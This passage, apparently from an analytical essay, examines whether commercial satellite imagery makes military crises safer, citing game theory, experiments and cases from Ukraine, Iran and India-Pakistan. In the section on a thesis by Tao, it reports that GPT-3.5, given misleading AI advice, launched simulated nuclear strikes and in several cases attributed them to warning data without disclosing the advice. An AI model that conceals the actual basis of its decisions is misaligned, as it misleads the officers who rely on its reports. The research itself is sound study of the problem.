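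They apply the theory to Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction made Iraq look guilty. The severity of the problem depends on what else the inspectors would see. Factories that produce nuclear material are large, few and often far from other secrets. Work on turning that material into bombs could take place at many military bases, so checking for it would reveal much more.

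Schelling had noticed the same problem. He recalled that hurricane winds once disabled a very large share of the B-36 bombers on which American retaliation then depended. An enemy who knew only that such accidents happen was no great danger, but one who knew that the bombers would be out of action until Friday might have been tempted to attack. Two governments that want peace may therefore both prefer not to know exactly when the other's forces are vulnerable.

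Coe and Vaynman also argue for the view that transparency makes crises safer. If a government can check compliance with its own satellites and spies, it can make a deal without sending inspectors. The great powers limited battleships between the world wars, but not armies or air forces, because they could count battleships through espionage. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could watch from outside. Better and cheaper satellites should therefore make more agreements possible, including between countries that have no spy satellites.

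This depends on two simplifications. Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm. For deals without inspectors, they also take the military balance as given, although a satellite that counts missile launchers also shows where they are. Unlike an inspector, who goes only where the host has agreed, a commercial satellite photographs a country that has agreed to nothing and received nothing in return.

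### When hidden strength causes war

Most of these arguments concern fear of attack. The political scientist James Fearon offered a different account in his 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War". War is expensive, so there is nearly always some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. They may fail to reach it because each knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and each has a reason to exaggerate that strength.

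Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Country B thinks there is a 70% chance that A is weak and would have a 50% chance of winning a war, and a 30% chance that A is strong and would have an 80% chance. A weak A would accept 40 and a strong A would demand 70. If B offers 70, it keeps 30 for certain. If it offers 40, it keeps 60 when A is weak and fights when A is strong, and fighting a strong A is worth 10 to B. Offering 40 is therefore worth 45 on average, which is more than 30, so B offers 40 and accepts a 30% chance of war. If satellite images showed B that A was strong, it would offer 70 and there would be no war.

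Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori went further in "Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War" (2008), showing that even countries that begin with no secrets may create them. If each can choose its armaments in private, it gains by keeping the other uncertain about them, and that uncertainty leads to a risk of war. On their account, anything that makes armaments visible removes a cause of war.

Images reveal only some kinds of strength, however. B could have used them to count A's tanks, but would have learned little about whether A's soldiers would fight, which is what American officials misjudged about Ukraine's soldiers in 2022. Some strength also disappears when the enemy sees it. If A wins 80% of the time because B doesn't know where A's missiles are, revealing them brings the figure back towards 50%, so A will try to keep them hidden. Open images therefore help most with strength that survives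 exposure, such as a large fleet or stock of shells.

Fearon also described wars that begin because one side is growing stronger and cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later. Visible rearmament could provoke such a war by showing a rival that it will be in a weaker position if it waits. The reply, which Coe and Vaynman take from earlier theorists, is that a country has much less reason to rearm if it knows its rivals will see and punish it. The threat of punishment works only if rivals can respond before the country finishes rearming.

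### Observations that would count for each view

The two views predict different behaviour in enough places to be worth testing.

| Situation | Expected if transparency makes crises safer | Expected if it makes them more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Public images show an enemy's forces at rest | Leaders delay mobilising or end an alert | Leaders stay on alert and planners use the images to choose targets |
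| Analysts expose a planned attack | The attacker drops it and tries nothing else | The attacker moves sooner or makes a smaller strike |
| Tracking of mobile missiles improves | Owners keep launchers in garrison and launch rules as they were | Owners disperse launchers earlier and let junior officers launch |
| A false report of an attack spreads | Independent checks stop it before anyone acts | Forces go on alert before the correction arrives |
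| An incident becomes public | Leaders use the evidence to justify a compromise | Leaders reject terms that they had accepted in private |

A crisis that ends peacefully is poor evidence by itself, because the government under suspicion may never have meant to attack. Records of what leaders believed at the time are much better evidence, especially if they show q falling after someone saw a picture. A deliberate attack by a government that preferred war to peace is good evidence about deterrence by detection but weak evidence about reciprocal fear, however much satellite coverage there was.

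Governments with their own spy satellites are also poor test cases. If Washington stays calm after commercial images appear, the reason may be secret images it received a week earlier. The most informative crises would be between countries with few satellites of their own, because the images they buy give them new information.

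## Evidence on transparency and crises

Real crises seldom provide such a clear test, and leaders rarely explain afterwards which image changed their minds. Experiments partly make up for this because researchers can control what each participant sees before that participant decides whether to attack.

### Volunteers facing a false alarm

In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, saw a computer report of incoming American missiles and correctly judged it false. *AI-nuclear integration*, an undergraduate thesis by Tao, put 113 volunteers in a similar position. Each worked through five imaginary crises with North Korea and had a minute and 45 seconds for each one. They read 25 warning indicators, estimated the chance that North Korea would launch, and decided whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether a launch had followed. Two of the three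 groups also read a risk assessment they believed came from an AI model, though Tao controlled its contents.

In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the supposed AI put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a first strike.

| Group | Share that struck first |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| AI advice that had been reliable in the earlier crises | 31.4% |
| AI advice that had been badly wrong once | 9.1% |

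These percentages correspond to 3 of 34, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44 people, so the main result comes from about eight extra launches. About 68% of the volunteers reported no relevant expertise. Tao also had no group that received the same advice from a person, so the volunteers may have been deferring to a confident adviser rather than to a machine.

The volunteers behaved much as the model of striking out of fear predicts. They tended to strike once they put the chance of an enemy launch above roughly 61%, and their own estimates predicted 89% of their decisions. An adviser that gives an estimate of 67% can raise the estimate of anyone who believes it above that threshold, even if the underlying evidence hasn't changed.

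This result supports the view that faster warning can make crises more dangerous, at least when people stop checking the warnings. It also suggests a simple remedy, since one visible failure brought launches back to the level of the group without AI. Public sources such as the Pentagon pizza account may protect their followers in the same way, because they are wrong so often.

Tao ran the same test on two older language models, ten times in each condition. Neither model launched without the AI advice. With it, GPT-3.5 launched nine times and GPT-4 four times. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 did not mention the advice and attributed the launch to the warning data instead. Both models are far behind current ones, so these rates are a poor guide to how current models would behave. The misleading explanations matter more, because if several programs follow another's advice without disclosing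 it, an officer could mistake one program's error for agreement among all of them. Tao recommends that separate warning systems not read each other's output.

Future officers did better than the public in a simpler task. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. The cadets had ten seconds or less for each picture. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, from a supposed AI or human analyst, and they could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022.

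The researchers estimate that about 8% of cadets and 18% of the public would follow the AI's advice when it was wrong and the picture was clear enough to check. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told that an adviser had been extensively tested, while the public made no such distinction. But the public had scored only 52% in practice, close to chance, compared with 77% for the cadets, so they had more reason to take advice. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers allowed for practice scores, though the two surveys were three years apart.

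The opposite mistake, ignoring good advice, appeared in about 44% of the cadets' trials. That probably overstates their distrust, because the comparison may count rounds in which a cadet already agreed with the software and had nothing to change. It covers 516 trials, close to the 524 expected if it included every easy round with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues recall a case outside the laboratory, in 1988, when the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew overrode it and shot the airliner down.

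The study tested cadets, who have never held command in a crisis, on a task involving aircraft silhouettes, which is very different from deciding whether to go to war. Still, it gives some support to the hope that training can keep an alarm from leading to an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly predicts that over-reliance on software will decline as armies gain experience with it.

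### Images and the pressure to escalate

Public images can also affect a crisis through voters. In *Private Eyes in the Sky*, Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos (2021) used survey experiments to study how commercial satellite images affect support for leaders and their foreign policies. They distinguished images that verify or contradict what a government has already said from images that reveal something it has not acknowledged. Commercial images shifted opinion and, depending on what they showed, strengthened or weakened the effect of similar information from the government.

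This result does not fully support either view of crisis stability. When a president announces that an enemy is preparing to attack, a private company's pictures make it harder for him to rally support for a strike if they show empty fields, and easier if they show missiles. The experiments measure public opinion, which a leader may ignore, especially in a crisis that lasts only days.

In *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program*, published by Good Authority, the political scientists Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos describe a case from 2021. Private researchers found more than 100 suspected missile silos under construction in western China, and days later others identified new underground work at a Chinese nuclear test site. US Strategic Command, which runs America's nuclear forces, then all but confirmed the silos on Twitter. The US government had probably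 known about them for a long time. Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos suggest that it may have kept quiet to protect its sources, or to avoid pressure at home to take a harder line with Beijing.

If the second motive was real, officials believed that publicity makes restraint harder. Yet the disclosure led to no military crisis. Silos take years to build, so nobody had to decide anything that week, and the episode cannot show how the same pictures would affect a standoff over Taiwan.

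### What the disclosures of 2022 achieved

Before Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States published intelligence about the plan unusually quickly, and commercial images let outsiders check part of it. These disclosures are the fullest recent test of "deterrence by detection", and they did not deter Putin, who attacked even though his army was in public view and Washington had told him it knew his intentions.

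One failure is weak evidence of how often exposure works. A government that gave up a smaller plan because of satellite pictures would have no reason to admit it. Russia's spring build-up of 2021, which ended without an invasion, might have been such a case or a rehearsal. The failure does show the limit of the theory. Exposure makes an attack less attractive, but Putin expected to win in days and was willing to attack anyway.

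The disclosures seem to have done more to help the response to the invasion than to prevent it. Defense One (2025) credits the images with helping Washington persuade allies to disregard Moscow's denials, and even attributes Ukraine's survival as a sovereign state partly to their release. The claim about persuasion needs qualifying, because the French and German intelligence services never disputed that the troops were there but still doubted a full invasion until the last day.

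By the time Russia attacked, the facts were no longer in dispute. The European Union agreed its first sanctions on 23 February 2022, after Russia had recognised two breakaway regions, and a much heavier package two days later. In 2014, when Russian soldiers without insignia seized Crimea and Moscow denied that they were its own, the EU took more than two weeks to sanction 21 individuals and about five months to restrict whole sectors of the Russian economy. The faster response in 2022 suggests that the disclosures helped, but the cases differ in more than publicity. An invasion aimed at a European capital would have alarmed the allies even without satellite pictures, and governments had had eight years to regret their caution over Crimea.

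The effect on ordinary people is easier to measure. *Correcting misinformation about the Russia-Ukraine War reduces false beliefs* (Porter, Scott and colleagues, 2024) reports simultaneous experiments run in late 2022 in Belarus, Estonia, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine. Fact-checks reduced belief in false claims that favoured Russia, mainly among Russians and Ukrainians, but did not change which side people supported. This fits the idea that exposing a pretext for war discredits it without reducing people's will to fight.

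The images were also less independent of Washington than they looked. Breaking Defense's *How US intel worked with commercial satellite firms to reveal Ukraine info* (2022) reports that American intelligence officials said they had helped coordinate the effort with the private companies. That did not make the images false, and anyone could check Maxar's against videos from the ground. But the government could also encourage companies to stop publishing, and by 2026 officials were quietly doing so over Iran, according to industry sources in Breaking Defense's *Nowhere to hide* (2026).

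Ukraine's behaviour is a small piece of evidence against the fear that transparency provokes pre-emption. For four months its leaders could see images of an army massing on their border, and they did not strike first. In the model, striking first had little value to Ukraine however likely the invasion became, because an attack on the assembly areas would have destroyed only a fraction of the Russian force and lost Kyiv much of its foreign sympathy.

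### Did Washington strike Iran out of fear?

On 28 February 2026, hours after the attack on Iran began, American officials described to reporters what sounded like a textbook case of reciprocal fear. They said there were signs Iran might strike American forces in the Middle East, "perhaps preemptively", as quoted in The New Arab's *Pentagon tells Congress no sign that Iran was going to attack US*. One official said Trump was not going to let those forces sit and absorb attacks. WTOP carried an Associated Press report of the same claim, in which the officials spoke on condition of anonymity.

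Administration officials contradicted the claim about a day later. On 1 March they told congressional staff in closed briefings that no intelligence suggested Iran had planned to attack first, according to two people familiar with the briefings (Stewart and Pamuk, 2026, *Pentagon tells Congress no sign that Iran was going to attack US*). Four sources told ABC News that the briefers described a more general threat from Iran's missiles and its allied militias (*Trump admin told congressional staff that intel suggested Iran wasn't preparing*, 2026).

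The Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for limits on weapons, describes how senior members of the government then gave contradictory reasons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth suggested that Iran was planning pre-emptive strikes and building up missiles and drones as a shield for nuclear blackmail. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Israel had already decided to attack and that Washington acted to get ahead of Iran's retaliation against American forces. On his account, Iran would not have started the war.

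Rubio's version is the most interesting for the model because it produces a first strike without any enemy plan to attack. With the earlier starting values, peace is worth 0.6, striking first 0.4 and being struck 0.1. If an Israeli attack is certain and Iran is sure to answer it by hitting American bases, waiting is worth about 0.1, and Washington should strike. But that danger comes from an ally's decision. If Washington could have persuaded Israel to hold off, leaving a 5% chance of an Iranian attack, waiting would have been worth 0.575, well above the 0.4 for striking.

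The case therefore supports the reciprocal-fear argument only in a modified form. Fear of Iranian missiles may have helped decide how and when the United States joined, but it probably did not create the wish to attack. An Israeli official's statement that planners had fixed the date weeks earlier supports this, since a government cannot schedule a reaction to signs of an imminent attack weeks ahead. Officials also had an interest in calling the strike pre-emptive, because international law is more permissive toward a state that forestalls an attack than toward one that begins a war.

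None of these accounts describes open sources as influencing the American decision. Public images are more relevant to Iran's behaviour, which was mildly reassuring. Tehran could watch the aircraft gather for weeks but did not strike them on the ground, although parked refuelling tankers are among an air force's most valuable and vulnerable assets. Its leaders may still have hoped the talks in Geneva would succeed. They may also have concluded that a first strike would hurt the Americans without stopping them, and would guarantee a war that was not yet certain. Either way, a frightened government with good public information waited. Waiting turned out badly for it, so another government in its position may be less willing to wait.

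### India and Pakistan, May 2025

India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, fought for four days after India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May 2025 in response to the massacre of tourists in Kashmir. India has its own imaging satellites and Pakistan relies more on others, so public information might have mattered more in this conflict than in most recent crises.

Much of that information was wrong. On 10 May, within hours of Indian strikes, AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread on social media alongside fabricated satellite images of destroyed airfields, according to the Irregular Warfare Center, an American defence institution. The center says these fakes spread faster than any intelligence service could check them. Indian television channels had also reported an attack on the port of Karachi that never took place.

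The Center argues that such material can work without convincing anyone, as long as it creates enough uncertainty "that caution feels like weakness". In the model, this lowers the value of peace to a leader and therefore the threshold for striking. The argument is plausible, and the circumstances strongly favoured such an effect, since two nuclear-armed neighbours were exchanging missiles and an audience on each side was demanding victory.

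Yet India and Pakistan agreed to a ceasefire that same afternoon. American diplomacy and the two armies' direct telephone line contributed more to this than fact-checkers did. There is no public sign that either government changed its nuclear posture because of the fake audio, and commanders who hear of a nuclear alert on social media have more reliable ways to check it. The crisis therefore shows how the danger could arise, but not that it did. Four days of fighting is also too short a period to tell whether the system is safe or the two countries were lucky.

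Most commercial satellite images came too late to calm the crisis, though they helped historians and voters. Images published around and after the ceasefire showed craters and damaged buildings at several Pakistani air bases, but less destruction than either government had claimed. A rumour that India had hit a suspected nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills persisted after the fighting ended. An Indian air marshal denied it on 12 May, and the International Atomic Energy Agency later said that no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked radiation.

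Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, fell for a forged newspaper front page. Days after the ceasefire, he told the Senate that a British newspaper had called his country's air force the king of the skies. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn exposed the forgery. It could not have started a war, but Dar had a large staff and far more time to check it than a commander would have during an attack.

### Faked satellite pictures in the 2026 war

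A forged satellite image is more dangerous than a forged newspaper if people trust satellite images more than text. Early in the US-Israeli war with Iran, the Tehran Times, an English-language daily aligned with the Iranian state, posted before-and-after images that supposedly showed American radar equipment "completely destroyed" at a base in Qatar. Chopra (2026), in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, reports that researchers identified the picture as an AI-altered Google Earth image of a different base, in Bahrain.

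Fact-checkers had several independent ways to expose the fake. The German broadcaster DW matched the "before" picture to a Google Earth image from 10 February 2025, with every vehicle in the same place. In the "after" picture, buildings had changed shape. *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* (2026), from the Australian news agency AAP, adds that extra buildings had appeared at the edges of the frame and that Google's detection tool found a hidden watermark from Google's image generator.

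Exposing the forgery took at most nine days, since the war began on 28 February and Chopra's article appeared on 9 March. That is fast enough to correct a newspaper story but too slow to help a radar operator. The forgery was also easy to expose because the forgers started from a public image and used a generator that marks its output. A government with its own satellites could start from an image nobody else has and use software that leaves no mark.

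This fake is unlikely to have misled either side's commanders, because the Americans knew the condition of their own radar and Iran had satellite pictures of the bases it was attacking. Members of the public and governments in the region without either source had the most reason to believe it. A smaller Gulf state unsure whether American defences still protected it would have been a better target for the forgers than either combatant.

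The false picture was also partly true, which makes this kind of forgery harder to dismiss. Iran had hit the base in Bahrain, and verified images published by The New York Times showed damage there, including to a white dome that appears in the forgery. An observer who learned that the picture was fake might wrongly conclude that the base was intact. Authentic pictures can also be called fake. An X account accused The New York Times of publishing an AI-made picture of crowds in Tehran after Iran named its new supreme leader, but PolitiFact (2026) found that the picture was authentic.

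A second forgery, of a burning American base in Kuwait, circulated on Facebook, Instagram and Threads on 8 and 9 April. Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* reports that it matched no genuine satellite image of American bases there and carried the same kind of watermark as the first. The British fact-checkers could make this comparison because older pictures of the bases existed. Hvylya's *Real satellite images vanish over the Middle East*, a Ukrainian report drawing on The Economist, argues that Planet's delays had left no ready baseline for checking fabrications. That goes a little too far, because Airbus images and old Google Earth captures were still available, but it is right about damage from the previous few days, which an archive cannot show.

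These cases support the view that transparency corrects errors, provided that the errors are not urgent and real images remain on sale. They do not show what would happen if a forged image of missiles leaving their garrison appeared during a nuclear crisis. The two forgeries were also crude, so they are a poor guide to what a competent intelligence service would produce, and a very good forgery might never be identified as fake.

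### Can anyone find the nuclear weapons?

The counterforce argument depends on whether an attacker could find an enemy's nuclear weapons, and the evidence differs greatly between fixed and mobile weapons.

Silos are easy to find, and *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) reports that open-source researchers discovered 320 new ones in China in 2021. Korda works at the Federation of American Scientists, whose team had for years followed hints in Chinese state media about the country's nuclear forces. The discovery made the silos' coordinates public, but American intelligence almost certainly had them already, so it changed what the public knew more than what a likely attacker could hit.

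Visible silos may protect their owner. According to Good Authority, analysts speculated that Beijing wanted its silos seen as part of what the nuclear expert James Acton called a "shell game", in which an enemy cannot tell loaded silos from empty ones. An attacker who sent two warheads at each of 320 silos would need 640, about two-fifths of the 1,550 that the United States could deploy under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026. If each warhead had a 90% chance of destroying its target, about three silos would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 320 would be about 4%. China also has missiles on trucks and submarines.

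Submarines in port are nearly as visible as silos. The Loop's *Using emerging technology for escalation management* describes a free European radar image of Gadzhievo, a Russian submarine base in the Arctic, from 26 February 2022. Probably only two submarines were still in port, which, according to the article, normally happens only during strategic nuclear exercises. The next day, Putin announced a special alert for Russia's nuclear forces.

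Anyone looking at that image could have concluded either that Russia was preparing a nuclear strike or that it was protecting its submarines as a war began in a neighboring country. Washington judged the risk low and left its alert level unchanged. This is weak evidence against the fear that visible dispersal provokes the other side, because the Americans had much better intelligence than a free radar image. A country that had only the image might have been more nervous.

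The image shows that the submarines had left, but not where they went. A submarine moving at ten knots could be anywhere within about 620,000 square kilometres of sea after one day, an area larger than France. Commercial satellites photograph the surface, and a missile submarine can stay below it for months. Open sources can therefore reveal that a fleet has dispersed, which might raise an enemy's suspicion, without helping the enemy respond.

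Mobile missiles are the middle case, and the record of hunting them has improved. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircrews reported destroying about 80 of Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, but the US Air Force's official survey afterwards found no indisputable proof that they had destroyed any. Many of the targets were probably decoys or ordinary trucks. In June 2025, Israel claimed to have put more than half of Iran's launchers out of action in twelve days.

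Even if that claim is accurate, it describes the success of an air force that controlled the sky and had the help of drones and agents on the ground. Iran still fired several hundred ballistic missiles, and one of the last killed four people in Beersheba on the morning of the ceasefire. *The Glass Battlefield*, from the Middle East Forum, an American advocacy group, says commercial imagery made the battlefield in the same war transparent to a global audience. That is a fair description of the bombed buildings, but it fits poorly for the launchers, which Israel most needed to see.

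Israel's drone hunt in 2026 did not stop Iran from firing either. Full Fact cites a CBS News report from early April, more than five weeks after the opening strike, that an overnight Iranian attack had injured 15 Americans.

Destroying half of the launchers is a great success in a conventional war, but a disarming nuclear strike would have to destroy nearly all of them. Many launchers are also found because the flash of a launch reveals their position, which is too late if the first missile carries a nuclear warhead. The hunts in Iran are therefore evidence against the most alarming claims about counterforce. However, they took place in one country with limited air defences, and Iran's crews had less to lose by hiding badly than a nuclear power's crews would.

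The improvement since 1991, from no confirmed launchers to perhaps half, could still alarm Pakistan or North Korea into scattering its missiles earlier in a crisis.

Governments might use the same satellites to limit weapons that they cannot reliably find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes an interim agreement that would keep New START's limits on launchers and warheads, restart data exchanges, and replace on-site inspections with satellite counts. SALT II, a 1979 Soviet-American treaty, also relied largely on each side's own satellites for verification. The proposal's new feature is a set of "cooperative" steps in which each side would expose its weapons so that the other could count them.

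This would put into practice Schelling's idea of letting the innocent prove their innocence. It would also avoid some of the difficulty that Coe and Vaynman describe, because the owner chooses when to show the launchers and can drive them away afterwards. No government has signed such an agreement, so its benefits remain hypothetical. The proposal also suggests that satellites cannot yet find hidden launchers by themselves, since otherwise the owners would not need to park them in the open.
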